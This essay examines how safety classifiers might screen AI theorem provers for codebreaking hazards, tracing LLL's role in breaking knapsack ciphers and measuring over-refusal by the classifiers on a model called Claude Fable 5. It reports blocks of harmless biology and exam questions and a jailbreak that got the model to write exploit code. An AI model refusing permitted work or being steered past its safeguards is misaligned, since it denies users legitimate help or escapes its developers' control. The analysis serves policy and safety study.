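Adi Shamir announced the first break of the basic Merkle–Hellman cipher in the spring of 1982 and described it in *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Breaking the Basic Merkle-Hellman Cryptosystem* (1983). His attack did not use LLL. In the example, the receiver decrypts with the multiplier 16 and the modulus 67. Multiplying the public weight 63 by 16 gives 15 × 67 + 3. Because the remainder 3 is small, 15/63 must be close to 16/67, which is about 0.239. The fraction 8/34 must be close to it for the same reason. An attacker knows the denominators 63 and 34 and looks for numerators that make a few such fractions nearly equal. She doesn't need the exact secret, since any multiplier and modulus that turn the public weights back into an easy list will decrypt the messages.

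Finding the numerators is an integer-programming problem, one whose unknowns are whole numbers that must satisfy several inequalities. Shamir solved it with an algorithm that Hendrik Lenstra, a co-inventor of LLL, had devised in 1981 for problems with a small, fixed number of unknowns. That algorithm contained an earlier form of lattice reduction, which inspired Lovász to find the faster one in LLL. Lenstra (1984), in *Integer Programming and Cryptography*, acknowledged that lattice reduction might be the only part useful for codebreaking. According to Odlyzko, nobody had implemented the full integer-programming algorithm, and continued fractions work better for the usual key sizes.

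Lenstra wrote his article to correct *Scientific American*, which had reported in August 1982 that Shamir could solve the knapsack problem in general. A general solution would have threatened nearly every cipher, as a fast method for SAT would. Shamir had solved only knapsacks disguised by Merkle and Hellman's method, so a reviewer who relied on the magazine would have badly overestimated the danger.

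LLL came into use against a stronger version of the cipher, in which the receiver disguises the list several times. Leonard Adleman used it in *On Breaking the Iterated Merkle-Hellman Public-Key Cryptosystem*, a paper for the August 1982 CRYPTO conference. Odlyzko credits Ernest Brickell with finally breaking the version with many disguises about two years later.

Lagarias and Odlyzko's attack is more general because it assumes nothing about how the receiver made the key. Its success depends on the knapsack's density, the number of weights divided by the number of bits in the largest weight. They proved that for almost all random knapsacks with density below about 0.645, the message is the shortest vector in the lattice. A Merkle–Hellman key with 100 weights of 200 bits has density 0.5, which is below this bound, although its weights are not random.

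Finding the shortest vector is a separate problem. If LLL did no better than its guarantee, the proof would cover only keys with very large weights, roughly 2,000 bits each for a key with 100 weights. In *Improving Lagarias-Odlyzko Algorithm for Average-Case Subset Sum*, Joux and Węgrzycki (2024) roughly halved the required weight length, the first such improvement in almost 40 years.

The algorithm performed much better in experiments than the proof guaranteed. At density 0.5, Lagarias and Odlyzko recovered the solution for all 10 random knapsacks with 40 weights and for 2 of 3 with 50 weights, allowing up to five attempts at each. A run with 50 weights took about 14 minutes on a Cray-1 supercomputer. They also solved all three of the small, doubly disguised Merkle–Hellman knapsacks they tried.

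Coster, Joux and colleagues (1992), in *Improved Low-Density Subset Sum Algorithms*, raised the density bound to about 0.941 by replacing the zeros in the last vector with halves. The solution then has entries of ½ and −½ instead of 1 and 0. In the example, this shortens it from about 1.73 to 1, which makes it easier to distinguish from other vectors. Above density 1, different messages generally share the same total, so the receiver can't tell them apart. The new bound therefore covers nearly every density at which an ordinary knapsack cipher can work, if the attacker can find the shortest vector. By 1993 finding it was practical for moderate sizes. Schnorr and Euchner (1993), in *Lattice basis reduction*, solved almost all random problems with up to 66 weights, most of them within minutes on a workstation.

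### The filters in March 1982

If a prover had produced the LLL paper in March 1982, when the preprint appeared, a topic blocklist would have covered the ciphers people knew. Even in 1985, Chor and Rivest's *A Knapsack Type Public Key Cryptosystem* divided public-key ciphers into those based on number theory and those based on knapsacks, with one exception that used error-correcting codes. A careful list would have included integer factoring, discrete logarithms, knapsacks and perhaps codes, but probably not lattices. It would have let through LLL, the tool that made the later attacks possible, and then blocked Shamir's paper and Lagarias and Odlyzko's, which are explicitly about knapsacks.

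In practice, people add a topic to a blocklist only after someone has used it in an attack or built a cipher on it. Lagrange, Gauss and Hermite had worked on the mathematics behind lattice reduction, according to *The Two Faces of Lattices in Cryptology*. In 1981 it would have looked no more dangerous than dozens of other parts of number theory, so anyone listing it in advance would have had to list most of the others too.

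Updating the list quickly would have helped only a little. After Shamir's announcement, a maintainer could have added integer programming and Diophantine approximation, the study of how closely fractions can approach other numbers. Lenstra and colleagues discuss Diophantine approximation in their paper, so the longer list could have caught the version that reached the journal in July, four months after the preprint became available.

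A keyword filter might have stopped the paper in March, but for the wrong reason. A rule meant to protect RSA would match the first word of the title, "Factoring". Factoring polynomials is easy, as the paper proves, and doesn't help anyone factor the integers in RSA keys. Searching for a longer phrase would not have fixed the error, because the paper also contains the words "factoring positive integers", in a remark that anyone who could factor integers could also completely factor polynomials whose coefficients share a common divisor. To help break RSA, the paper would have to show the reverse, that anyone who could factor polynomials could also factor integers.

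A maintainer who noticed the false positive would probably have added an exception for polynomials, which would have let LLL through. The keywords that Lenstra and colleagues put on the preprint, "polynomial algorithm", "polynomial factorization" and "basis reduction", would not have helped either. An undated catalogue record for the article does include "cryptography", but a cataloguer may well have added that after the attacks. A relevance classifier would have had the same difficulty, since the paper never mentions ciphers.

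A consequence check would not have found the attack just by having Merkle–Hellman on its target list. Running the polynomial-factoring program on public keys would have achieved nothing until someone thought of writing a ciphertext as a lattice. Even then, small tests could have made full-size keys look safer than they were. In experiments, Lagarias and Odlyzko found that LLL succeeded less often as the number of weights grew, and they suspected that it would eventually fail at any fixed density. A check that extrapolated from their results might have judged a key with 100 weights safe. Odlyzko later advised designers to assume that attackers could find the shortest vector efficiently.

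Cryptographers would have made better reviewers. *The Two Faces of Lattices in Cryptology* reports that they immediately understood the relevance of lattice reduction. But they would have had little reason to delay the paper for long, because Shamir broke the basic cipher that spring without LLL. A delay would mainly have protected the versions with several disguises, which more people might have adopted in the meantime.

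### What blocking LLL would have cost

Computer algebra would have lost a standard tool. Nguyễn (2010), in *The LLL Algorithm*, lists Maple, Mathematica, PARI, Magma and Sage among the systems that include LLL or a variant. The Magma handbook describes LLL as central to the system's work with lattices, which it says have uses in geometry, representation theory, algebraic number theory and the theory of error-correcting codes.

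Number theorists use LLL to approximate several numbers at once by fractions with the same denominator, and to find polynomial equations that a number satisfies. For example, given 3.1462643699, which is √2 + √3 to ten decimal places, LLL can suggest the polynomial x⁴ − 10x² + 1, which does have √2 + √3 as a root. Lenstra and colleagues described both uses in the original paper, so a filter that blocked the paper would also have blocked these uses.

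In optimisation, Lovász's reduction replaced a slower one in Hendrik Lenstra's integer-programming algorithm. The older reduction was fast only when the number of unknowns was fixed, whereas LLL remains efficient as the number grows. The change improved one of the main theoretical methods for integer programming, though it did not make the problem easy in general.

Cryptography would have suffered as well. Without LLL, knapsack ciphers with several disguises might have looked safe for longer, and people would have had a strong reason to use them because they were fast. Designers of the new lattice standards also choose key sizes by estimating how long the best lattice-reduction attacks, which use LLL's descendants, would take.

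## Classifiers that blocked whole fields in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked every request, and when one of them flagged a request as cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answered instead. The classifiers did not flag mathematics, but they are relevance classifiers in large-scale public use, so they give some idea of what would happen if a developer put one on a theorem prover.

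### What happened to a flagged request

Anthropic released the same model under two names. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Fable 5 went to everyone else. When a classifier fired on Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 took over and the user saw a notice, which Anthropic considered far better for the user than a refusal. Another classifier checked for distillation, collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor.

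Anthropic aimed the cyber classifiers at attacks but deliberately made the biology and chemistry classifiers block most requests in their fields. It had long blocked a narrow set of questions about bioweapons but was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, Mythos 5 outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although nobody had trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic released the model with safeguards it knew were too broad rather than spend weeks or months refining them first.

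Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that one restriction deliberately weakened the model's answers to some requests about building advanced AI without users' knowledge. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03 per cent of traffic. It apologised within about a day and said it would make the restriction visible. A hidden limit would be especially bad in a theorem prover, because a mathematician who got no proof couldn't tell whether the problem was hard or the model had been restricted.

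The checks also cover files, saved memory and search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker model keeps the conversation until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again. If a classifier covered cryptography and a prover searched the literature during a run of several days, one paper about codebreaking in the results could switch the rest of the run to a weaker model.

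### From written rules to a safety margin

The classifiers start from a written constitution, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes as a collection of rules that separate allowed from blocked content. To revise the biology classifier, staff rewrote the rules, described harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful material. The classifier therefore learns a boundary that people have already described. It can apply the rules to new wording, but people can't write rules or examples for hazards they haven't thought of.

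Anthropic has also used a two-stage screen. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes one on Claude Opus 5, a later model, in which a probe reads the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a request and passes anything suspicious to another check. Fewer requests then need closer examination.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes which cybersecurity requests the model's classifiers block. They block plainly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws, which could come from a defender. They also block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

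The margin reduces the chance that a harmful request will get through because the classifier misjudged it slightly. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past the safeguards, since a user who gets slightly past the boundary may reach only material that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic considered an early bypass to be of this kind. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into identifying some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code to demonstrate an exploit. Several weaker models could do the same. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

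### How many harmless requests the classifiers stopped

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Outside testers found much higher rates on some kinds of work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from several of these testers. An unsigned, self-published report, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, describes a small test on exam questions.

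| Who counted | Out of what | Share blocked or rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All sessions, early data | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in its general index | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| The unsigned report | 120 exam questions | 36% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These numbers are compatible because they have different denominators. Anthropic's figure averages over all users, including the many who never ask about biology. It counts a session with a hundred requests once, and it includes justified blocks. It is therefore not a false-positive rate, and it can be low even if a biology teacher can hardly use the model.

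Vals AI's results show that an overall average can hide a large drop on one benchmark. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead of accepting answers from the weaker model, Opus 4.8, Fable 5's overall score barely moved, from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent. The difference consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked more than a third of the set.

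The report is unsigned, so it deserves some caution, but its method is simple and well described. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice questions, and put each one to Fable 5 in a separate session. A program recorded whether an answer or an error came back. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions under the same conditions, so Fable 5's classifiers probably caused the 43 blocks.

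The overall block rate of 36 per cent depends on which subjects the tester chose, so the results for single subjects are more useful. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 in virology, which is much closer to the dangerous material. They blocked 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. They blocked none in computer security, philosophy, econometrics or high-school mathematics.

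Users also complained, though their complaints don't show how often the classifiers blocked harmless requests. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" for launch, according to Goldman. Anthropic's head of product management conceded in advance that the model would block some harmless requests.

In August Anthropic revised the biology classifier, and in its own tests the revision cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent across its products. People asking about symptoms or lab results benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the same 85 per cent more narrowly, as a reduction in blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine.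 Neither description includes the starting rate. If the classifier had blocked 90 of every 100 such requests before, it would now block about 14.

The next version, Fable 5.1, came out at the beginning of September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) lists excessive refusals among the complaints it was meant to address. Anthropic reported 60 per cent fewer cyber false positives, partly because it had decided to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. Some of the improvement therefore came from a change in the rules rather than a more accurate classifier. The system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that Anthropic doesn't intend to block, so a harmless request doesn't count as one if Anthropic's rules prohibit it.

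The evidence for mathematics is limited. Even if the classifiers blocked 18 per cent of high-school mathematics questions, a sample of 15 would contain no blocks about one time in 20. Exam questions are also a poor guide to how the classifiers treat professional work. The classifiers allowed every exam question on computer security, yet Anthropic's help page implies that in September the false-positive rate was higher for cybersecurity than for biology. A classifier could similarly allow every school exercise on prime numbers but block a number theorist's questions.

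The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives a better indication of how often the classifiers blocked mathematics. Fable 5 solved 87 per cent of the easier tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and 88 per cent of the hardest. If refusals counted as failures, the classifiers could have stopped at most about one problem in eight. They probably stopped far fewer, unless the weaker model answered some of the problems.

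### Where codebreaking falls in the cyber categories

After the launch, Anthropic published a list, in four categories, of the activities its cyber classifiers are meant to block or allow. The list has no entry for finding mathematical weaknesses in ciphers, so the last column here is a guess based on the nearest entries.

| Category | Intended treatment | Anthropic's examples | Codebreaking work that might belong here |
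|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Block | Ransomware, malware, compromising a certificate authority | Forging certificates with a factored key |
| High-risk dual use | Block until Anthropic has better access controls | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Turning a new attack on a cipher into a tool |
| Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests but block a large fraction | Scanning public systems, testing protocols such as TLS | Searching public certificates for weak keys |
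| Benign | Allow | Debugging, textbook security, historical vulnerabilities | Explaining Fermat's factoring method |

The entry on TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, is the only one about testing cryptography. Testing TLS means examining how two computers agree on keys and exchange messages. This is different from looking for a faster way to compute discrete logarithms. Such a method would break many TLS connections, even if its description never mentioned TLS.

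Hanno Böck's search through public certificates for his work on printer keys resembles the scanning that Anthropic calls low-risk, so the classifiers might well have blocked it, although it led the manufacturers to fix the flaw. Fermat's method, which made the keys breakable, would have passed as textbook material or plain algebra, because the categories describe what somebody does to a computer system, and a theorem has no effect on one until somebody uses it.

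The entry on flaws that other models can't easily find comes closest to covering new mathematics. A previously unknown weakness in elliptic-curve signatures would fit its wording. But Anthropic explains the entry in terms of software, and a classifier trained on examples of software flaws might not recognise a flaw stated as a theorem. Applying the entry also requires knowing what other models can do, and the text of a request doesn't contain that information. A consequence check could supply part of it from its target list.

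Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI promised safeguards against new attacks on cryptography, but this had apparently not led to a revised list of fields by 6 December. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the version released in November, still names cybersecurity and biology as the fields where the classifiers send many requests to weaker models. It also advertises the model's skill at formalising mathematical proofs.

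### Which mathematicians could get verified access

A developer can tolerate more false positives if people who need the blocked abilities have another way to get them. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has offered three tiers since October. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming reported vulnerabilities, and both organisations and individuals can apply. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, for up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access covers testing of critical infrastructure such as power grids, for up to 25 approved users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Only organisations can apply for the two higher tiers.

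Anthropic's access tiers have no category for mathematicians. An independent cryptographer could apply for Defense Access with a government identity document and a description of her security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. But that tier is for defending systems, and its description doesn't cover searching for a new attack on a cipher. A university could apply for Red Team Access, which accepts evidence such as certificates in penetration testing and, for some applicants, published research. An in-house team must also confirm that somebody with authority over the system has approved each test in advance. A bank testing its own network can meet that requirement, but a team studying integer factoring can't, because nobody has authority over a mathematical problem.

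The separate Life Sciences Verification Program is a closer model, since it gives professionals adjusted safeguards for research and development in a whole field. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had opened it to applications by November. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is limited to select institutions with service agreements. A similar scheme for cryptographers seems feasible, because the field is small and most researchers have published papers that a reviewer could check. It would leave out students, amateurs and probably many researchers at small institutions. Nationality could also matter. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September, it gave access only to a set of US organisations. A similar limit could exclude researchers like the three inventors of LLL, who worked in the Netherlands and Hungary.

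They also would have had no reason to apply for permission to do cryptography, because they were factoring polynomials. Such a scheme helps people who know their work is sensitive, but not mathematicians whose harmless projects a classifier could flag as codebreaking. It also can't identify projects that seem harmless but turn out to be useful for codebreaking.

### What carries over to mathematics

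Much of Anthropic's procedure would transfer to theorem provers. Cryptographers could write rules, generate examples of known attacks and train a classifier to recognise them under unfamiliar names. Like Anthropic's classifiers, it could check outputs as well as prompts, whereas Mark Chen's rule at OpenAI covered only prompts. Frequent revision would also help, since the August update shows that a developer can remove many false positives within two months when it knows which harmless requests to allow.

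Sending flagged requests to a weaker model would work less well for mathematics. Either model can usually give a good answer about a blood test, but the gap between models on open mathematical problems can be very large. Opus 4.5, a predecessor of the fallback model, scored below 10 per cent on the hardest FrontierMath tier early in 2026, according to The Decoder. If only the strongest model can solve a problem, rerouting it has almost the same effect as refusing it. Each false positive caused by the safety margin would therefore hinder mathematicians more than it hinders most people with health questions.

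The larger difference is in how much a request reveals about its purpose. A question about biology often names an organism, a patient or a laboratory procedure, and these details suggest what the answer is for. They were enough for the August revision to separate most everyday health questions from virology, but they are not always enough. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen, and that captopril, a blood pressure drug, came from research on snake venom. It also warns that skilled attackers disguise their purpose.

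A theorem seldom has any such details. A request for short vectors in a lattice may come from someone factoring a polynomial or from someone breaking a knapsack cipher, and the two requests can differ only in their numbers. In biology, Anthropic can draw the safety margin around virology and leave most of medicine unblocked. In mathematics, there may be no separate set of harmless-looking requests to use as a margin, because the same statement can have both harmless and harmful uses. A margin wide enough to catch the LLL lattice-reduction algorithm in 1982 would have blocked much of number theory, as a blocklist would have.

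Some requests leave little doubt about their purpose, such as asking for the private key that matches someone else's public key, or for a program that forges signatures. A classifier could block these applications without blocking the theorems, much as Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. The protection this gives depends on how much work it takes to turn the theorem into an attack. With LLL, that took other people months, so blocking the application would have given some protection. A fast factoring algorithm needs no such work. Anyone who has it can run it on their own computer to break a public key, and Anthropic's classifiers can't detect that.

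## Screening OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on GitHub, all written by an unreleased AI model. The batch is large and varied enough to show what a relevance classifier would have to process if a developer used one to screen a theorem prover's output before publication.

### The release and its corrections

OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families. A family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model received about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. An average result took about as much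 computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 of the families, chosen because their problems were prominent. They range from number theory, geometry and algebra to theoretical computer science and mathematical physics. One paper settles how closely fractions can approach π. Another shows that at least six colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour.

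Reports differ on how much of the work Lean has checked. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives about 42 per cent of the main results, and Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* gives 300 results. These may be the same count, since 300 is about 42 per cent of 722. But The Economist, quoted in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), found checking code for only 127 papers. Even by the higher figure, more than half of the manuscripts have no machine check.

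A Lean file can also contain a different argument from the paper it accompanies. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found this in OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two distinct proofs. A filter therefore has to check both the paper and the Lean file.

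On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others, which left 719. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, a proof-checking system that runs on leading AI models, later found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, but the papers' main conclusions still held.

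Corrections of this kind would come too late to contain a hazard. OpenAI keeps earlier versions public when it revises a paper, which is good scholarly practice, but a dangerous passage would stay readable after the correction. Even if OpenAI removed the earlier version, readers could already have copied it. An error doesn't make a paper safe either, because an attacker may be able to repair the argument as easily as OpenAI's staff can.

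OpenAI appears to have said nothing in public about screening the manuscripts for hazards. It said it selected them for significance, and it consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to the summary in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the panel recommended releasing results promptly, with the model's name, the prompts and the computing costs. OpenAI gave an average cost but withheld the name and the prompts. It may have screened the batch privately. In their December statement about the withheld weaknesses, OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned close consultation with the US government on what to disclose and when, but they didn't connect this with the October papers.

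### About 39 held papers for fewer than three hazards

Suppose that 3 of the 722 manuscripts are hazardous, and that a relevance classifier catches 90 per cent of hazardous papers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. All three numbers are assumptions. On average, the classifier would flag 2.7 of the hazardous papers and about 36 of the 719 harmless ones, so about 7 per cent of the flagged papers would be hazardous.

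The total work depends on how long a specialist needs for each held paper. Many of the manuscripts exceed 100 pages, and Xie reports that some have 170 to 200. The last column below is based on an assumed 20 hours per paper (100 pages at five pages an hour).

| Assumed false-positive rate | Harmless papers held | Hazardous papers caught | Share of flags that are right | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
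| 5% | 36 | 2.7 | 7% | 770 hours |
| 1% | 7.2 | 2.7 | 27% | 200 hours |
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 2.7 | 79% | 70 hours |

At a 5 per cent false-positive rate, one specialist would read full-time for about 19 weeks. Catching every hazard instead of nine in ten would raise the share of correct flags only from 7 to just under 8 per cent. Reducing false positives matters far more for the workload, but it doesn't prevent misses. If the classifier has an independent 10 per cent chance of missing each of the three hazardous papers, the chance that at least one gets through is more than a quarter.

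Running several classifiers might catch fewer hazards than their individual miss rates suggest. Three classifiers that each missed 10 per cent of hazards would together miss only 0.1 per cent if their errors were independent, but AI reviewers of mathematics don't seem to fail independently. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI-assisted proof by Q. Tang in which OSVerify caught a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found nothing wrong. OSVerify then caught another error that broke the proof. Those reviewers were looking for mistakes rather than hazards, but models with similar training could also miss the same hazards.

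Twenty hours may well be too few. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Reading the Lean versions instead would not be quick either. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured the proofs in 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects and found that 40 per cent of them were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 per cent in Lean's main human-built library. A reviewer looking for one dangerous lemma would therefore have to read many claims that don't shorten the proof. Testing whether a suspicious lemma gives a working attack would take more time still, because the 20 hours cover only reading.

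A filter on the model's raw output would have to check more documents than one applied before publication. With a 5 per cent false-positive rate, it would flag about 200 of the 4,000 attempts, assuming each produced one document and nearly all were harmless. It could not safely skip failed attempts, because they may still contain useful partial results.

### Where the false positives would fall

A false-positive rate that averages 5 per cent could be much higher in some fields, as Anthropic's was for biology in Fable 5. Of Xie's 38 families, 9 are in number theory and arithmetic geometry, the use of geometry to study whole-number and fractional solutions of equations. If the same share held for the whole release, about 170 manuscripts would belong to these fields, though this is a rough guess because Xie favoured prominent problems. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of papers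 on other subjects, those papers would account for 5 or 6 of the 36 false positives. The remaining 30 or so would be in number theory and arithmetic geometry, where nearly one paper in five would be wrongly held.

The numbers are invented, but the clustering is likely because these fields share much of their vocabulary with cryptography. One family concerns the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, about elliptic curves. Another proves a case of the Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties, the higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. A third, on a conjecture of Chowla, studies whether numbers have an even or odd count of prime factors. None of these theorems, as stated, gives a way to recover a cryptographic key.

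The most celebrated paper in the batch would be an awkward case for a filter. It proves that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes, has no zeros in a certain strip, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. A comment quoted in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) mentions one use, which is computing square roots modulo a prime quickly without random choices. A standard method requires a number that is not a square modulo the prime. About half of all candidates qualify, so a program that picks at random usually finds one within a few tries. The new theorem guarantees that a short systematic search will also find one. This is a theoretical advance, but it doesn't help an attacker, because the random method already works.

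Square roots modulo a product of two primes are different, because anyone who can compute them can factor the product. For example, 3² and 25² both leave remainder 9 when divided by 77. The difference 25 − 3 = 22 shares the factor 11 with 77, and the sum 28 shares the factor 7. Someone who starts from 3 and has a fast way to find square roots of 9 modulo 77 will soon get 25 or its negative, and can then find the factors. A classifier sensitive enough to catch a new method for products would probably also flag the harmless result about primes, since the two descriptions can differ by a single word.

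Some results in computer science would also score high on relevance without helping anybody. Modern factoring methods end by solving a huge system of linear equations, so a classifier could reasonably connect them with the paper on multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that represent such systems. For n-by-n matrices, the paper lowers the theoretical number of operations from about n^2.37 to n^2.25. But Xie notes that the proof shows only that fast methods exist and gives no algorithm, so a consequence check would have nothing to run. Xie found the same preference for existence over construction in several other families.

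On 26 October OpenAI openly released its model's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis for experts to study. Under the hypothesis, solving a simple kind of SAT formula with n variables takes at least about 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. Its failure means that for every δ above zero, some algorithm needs at most about 2^(δn) steps. For a cipher written as a formula with 10,000 variables, such an algorithm would beat trying all 2¹²⁸ keys only if δ were below 0.0128. The disproof guarantees that algorithms this fast exist, but only up to constant factors, which could be enormous. A classifier that covered codebreaking should have held the paper until somebody had estimated those factors. About three weeks after the release, Mark Chen reportedly put SAT off limits to OpenAI's researchers.

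A hazard may also lie in a lemma rather than in the theorem in a paper's title, as it did with LLL. Xie's survey contains a harmless example. One of OpenAI's papers proves that certain circuits with three layers of logic gates must be very large. Within the month, Xie used a lemma from it to prove a similar bound for circuits of every fixed depth. To catch dangerous lemmas, a classifier would have to score a paper's main devices separately, which creates more chances for a false alarm. Assuming three devices in each of the 372 families, a 5 per cent false-positive rate on each device and independent errors, the classifier would hold about 14 per cent of the harmless families, or about 53.

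### What the missing papers reveal

The week after an Anthropic system proved the Riemann hypothesis, The Times asked mathematicians about the safety of encryption, and the Romanian news site Digi24 carried their answers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London found it telling that the many AI results included no work on encryption. He thought the companies were probably hiding such papers or selling them to the government. Marcus du Sautoy of Oxford suspected that somebody might already have broken a widely used cipher and kept it secret to exploit it. Rahul Santhanam, also at Oxford, had heard rumours that OpenAI and Anthropic already had efficient factoring algorithms.

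They were right that the companies were withholding findings, but those findings reportedly don't break 2,048-bit RSA, which weakens the rumour about factoring. Outsiders don't know when the discoveries were made, so they can't say whether OpenAI had found anything by 6 October.

The absence was not complete either. OpenAI had listed lattice cryptography among the fields of its ten August results. *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, by the satirical blogger therandomarchivist, reports that a Google research agent released papers on integer factoring and discrete logarithms on 25 November. This is weak evidence, but if the report is correct, at least one large developer was still publishing on the most sensitive topics.

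How much outsiders can infer from the absence of cryptography papers depends on which problems OpenAI gave the model. Consider an observer who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that OpenAI has a secret codebreaking result, and who assumes that it would then publish nothing on cryptography. If each of the 372 families would otherwise have had a 1 per cent chance of being about cryptography, the probability of a release with none would be about 2 per cent without a secret. The observer should then raise the estimate from 20 to about 91 per cent. But if OpenAI never gave the model any cryptography problems, the release was certain to contain no cryptography with or without a secret, and the estimate should stay at 20 per cent. OpenAI published the approximate number of problems but not the prompts, so outsiders can't tell which calculation applies.

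Small irregularities lead to the same guessing. Xie's survey includes a family numbered 376, although the release has only 372 families, so at least four numbers are unused. OpenAI may have merged some families or dropped a few weak results, but a suspicious reader could just as easily wonder what it had removed.

A more accurate filter makes the problem worse, because outsiders can infer more from a decision to hold a paper. With the assumed 5 per cent false-positive rate, an outsider who learned that a paper had been held should estimate a 7 per cent chance that it is hazardous. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance would be 79 per cent, and the paper's title would be a good hint to anyone looking for an attack. A developer could make a delay less revealing by delaying every paper in a field for a fixed period, but this would mean deliberately holding harmless work.

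OpenAI could also announce that it is withholding a result, as it did with its 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, which it kept from the public while a committee of five physicists checked it. After an announcement, people don't have to guess whether a secret exists, and chosen outsiders can judge whether the secrecy is justified. According to Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026), Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, strongly objects to private ownership of fundamental knowledge but accepts that a technique for breaking the encryption behind online commerce can legitimately stay secret. Announcing a withheld physics proof carries little risk, but if the result breaks a cipher, attackers would learn that a weakness exists, and even a vague description could help them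 find it.

### A dated test

All the calculations above assume that the classifier catches 90 per cent of hazards. A tester could measure the actual rate by giving the classifier old papers that were later used in attacks, along with only what people knew when each paper appeared, and counting how many it flags. For the LLL paper, the tester could include material on RSA and knapsack ciphers but nothing written after March 1982.

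Each paper that has been used in an attack needs a comparison group of perhaps 100 papers from the same year and branch of mathematics that nobody has used in one. Without this group, a classifier could score perfectly by flagging all of number theory. The tester would set the threshold so that the classifier flags 5 per cent of the comparison papers, then count how many of the attack papers it catches. Some of the comparison papers may be hazards that nobody has noticed yet, so the measured false-positive rate would be slightly too high.

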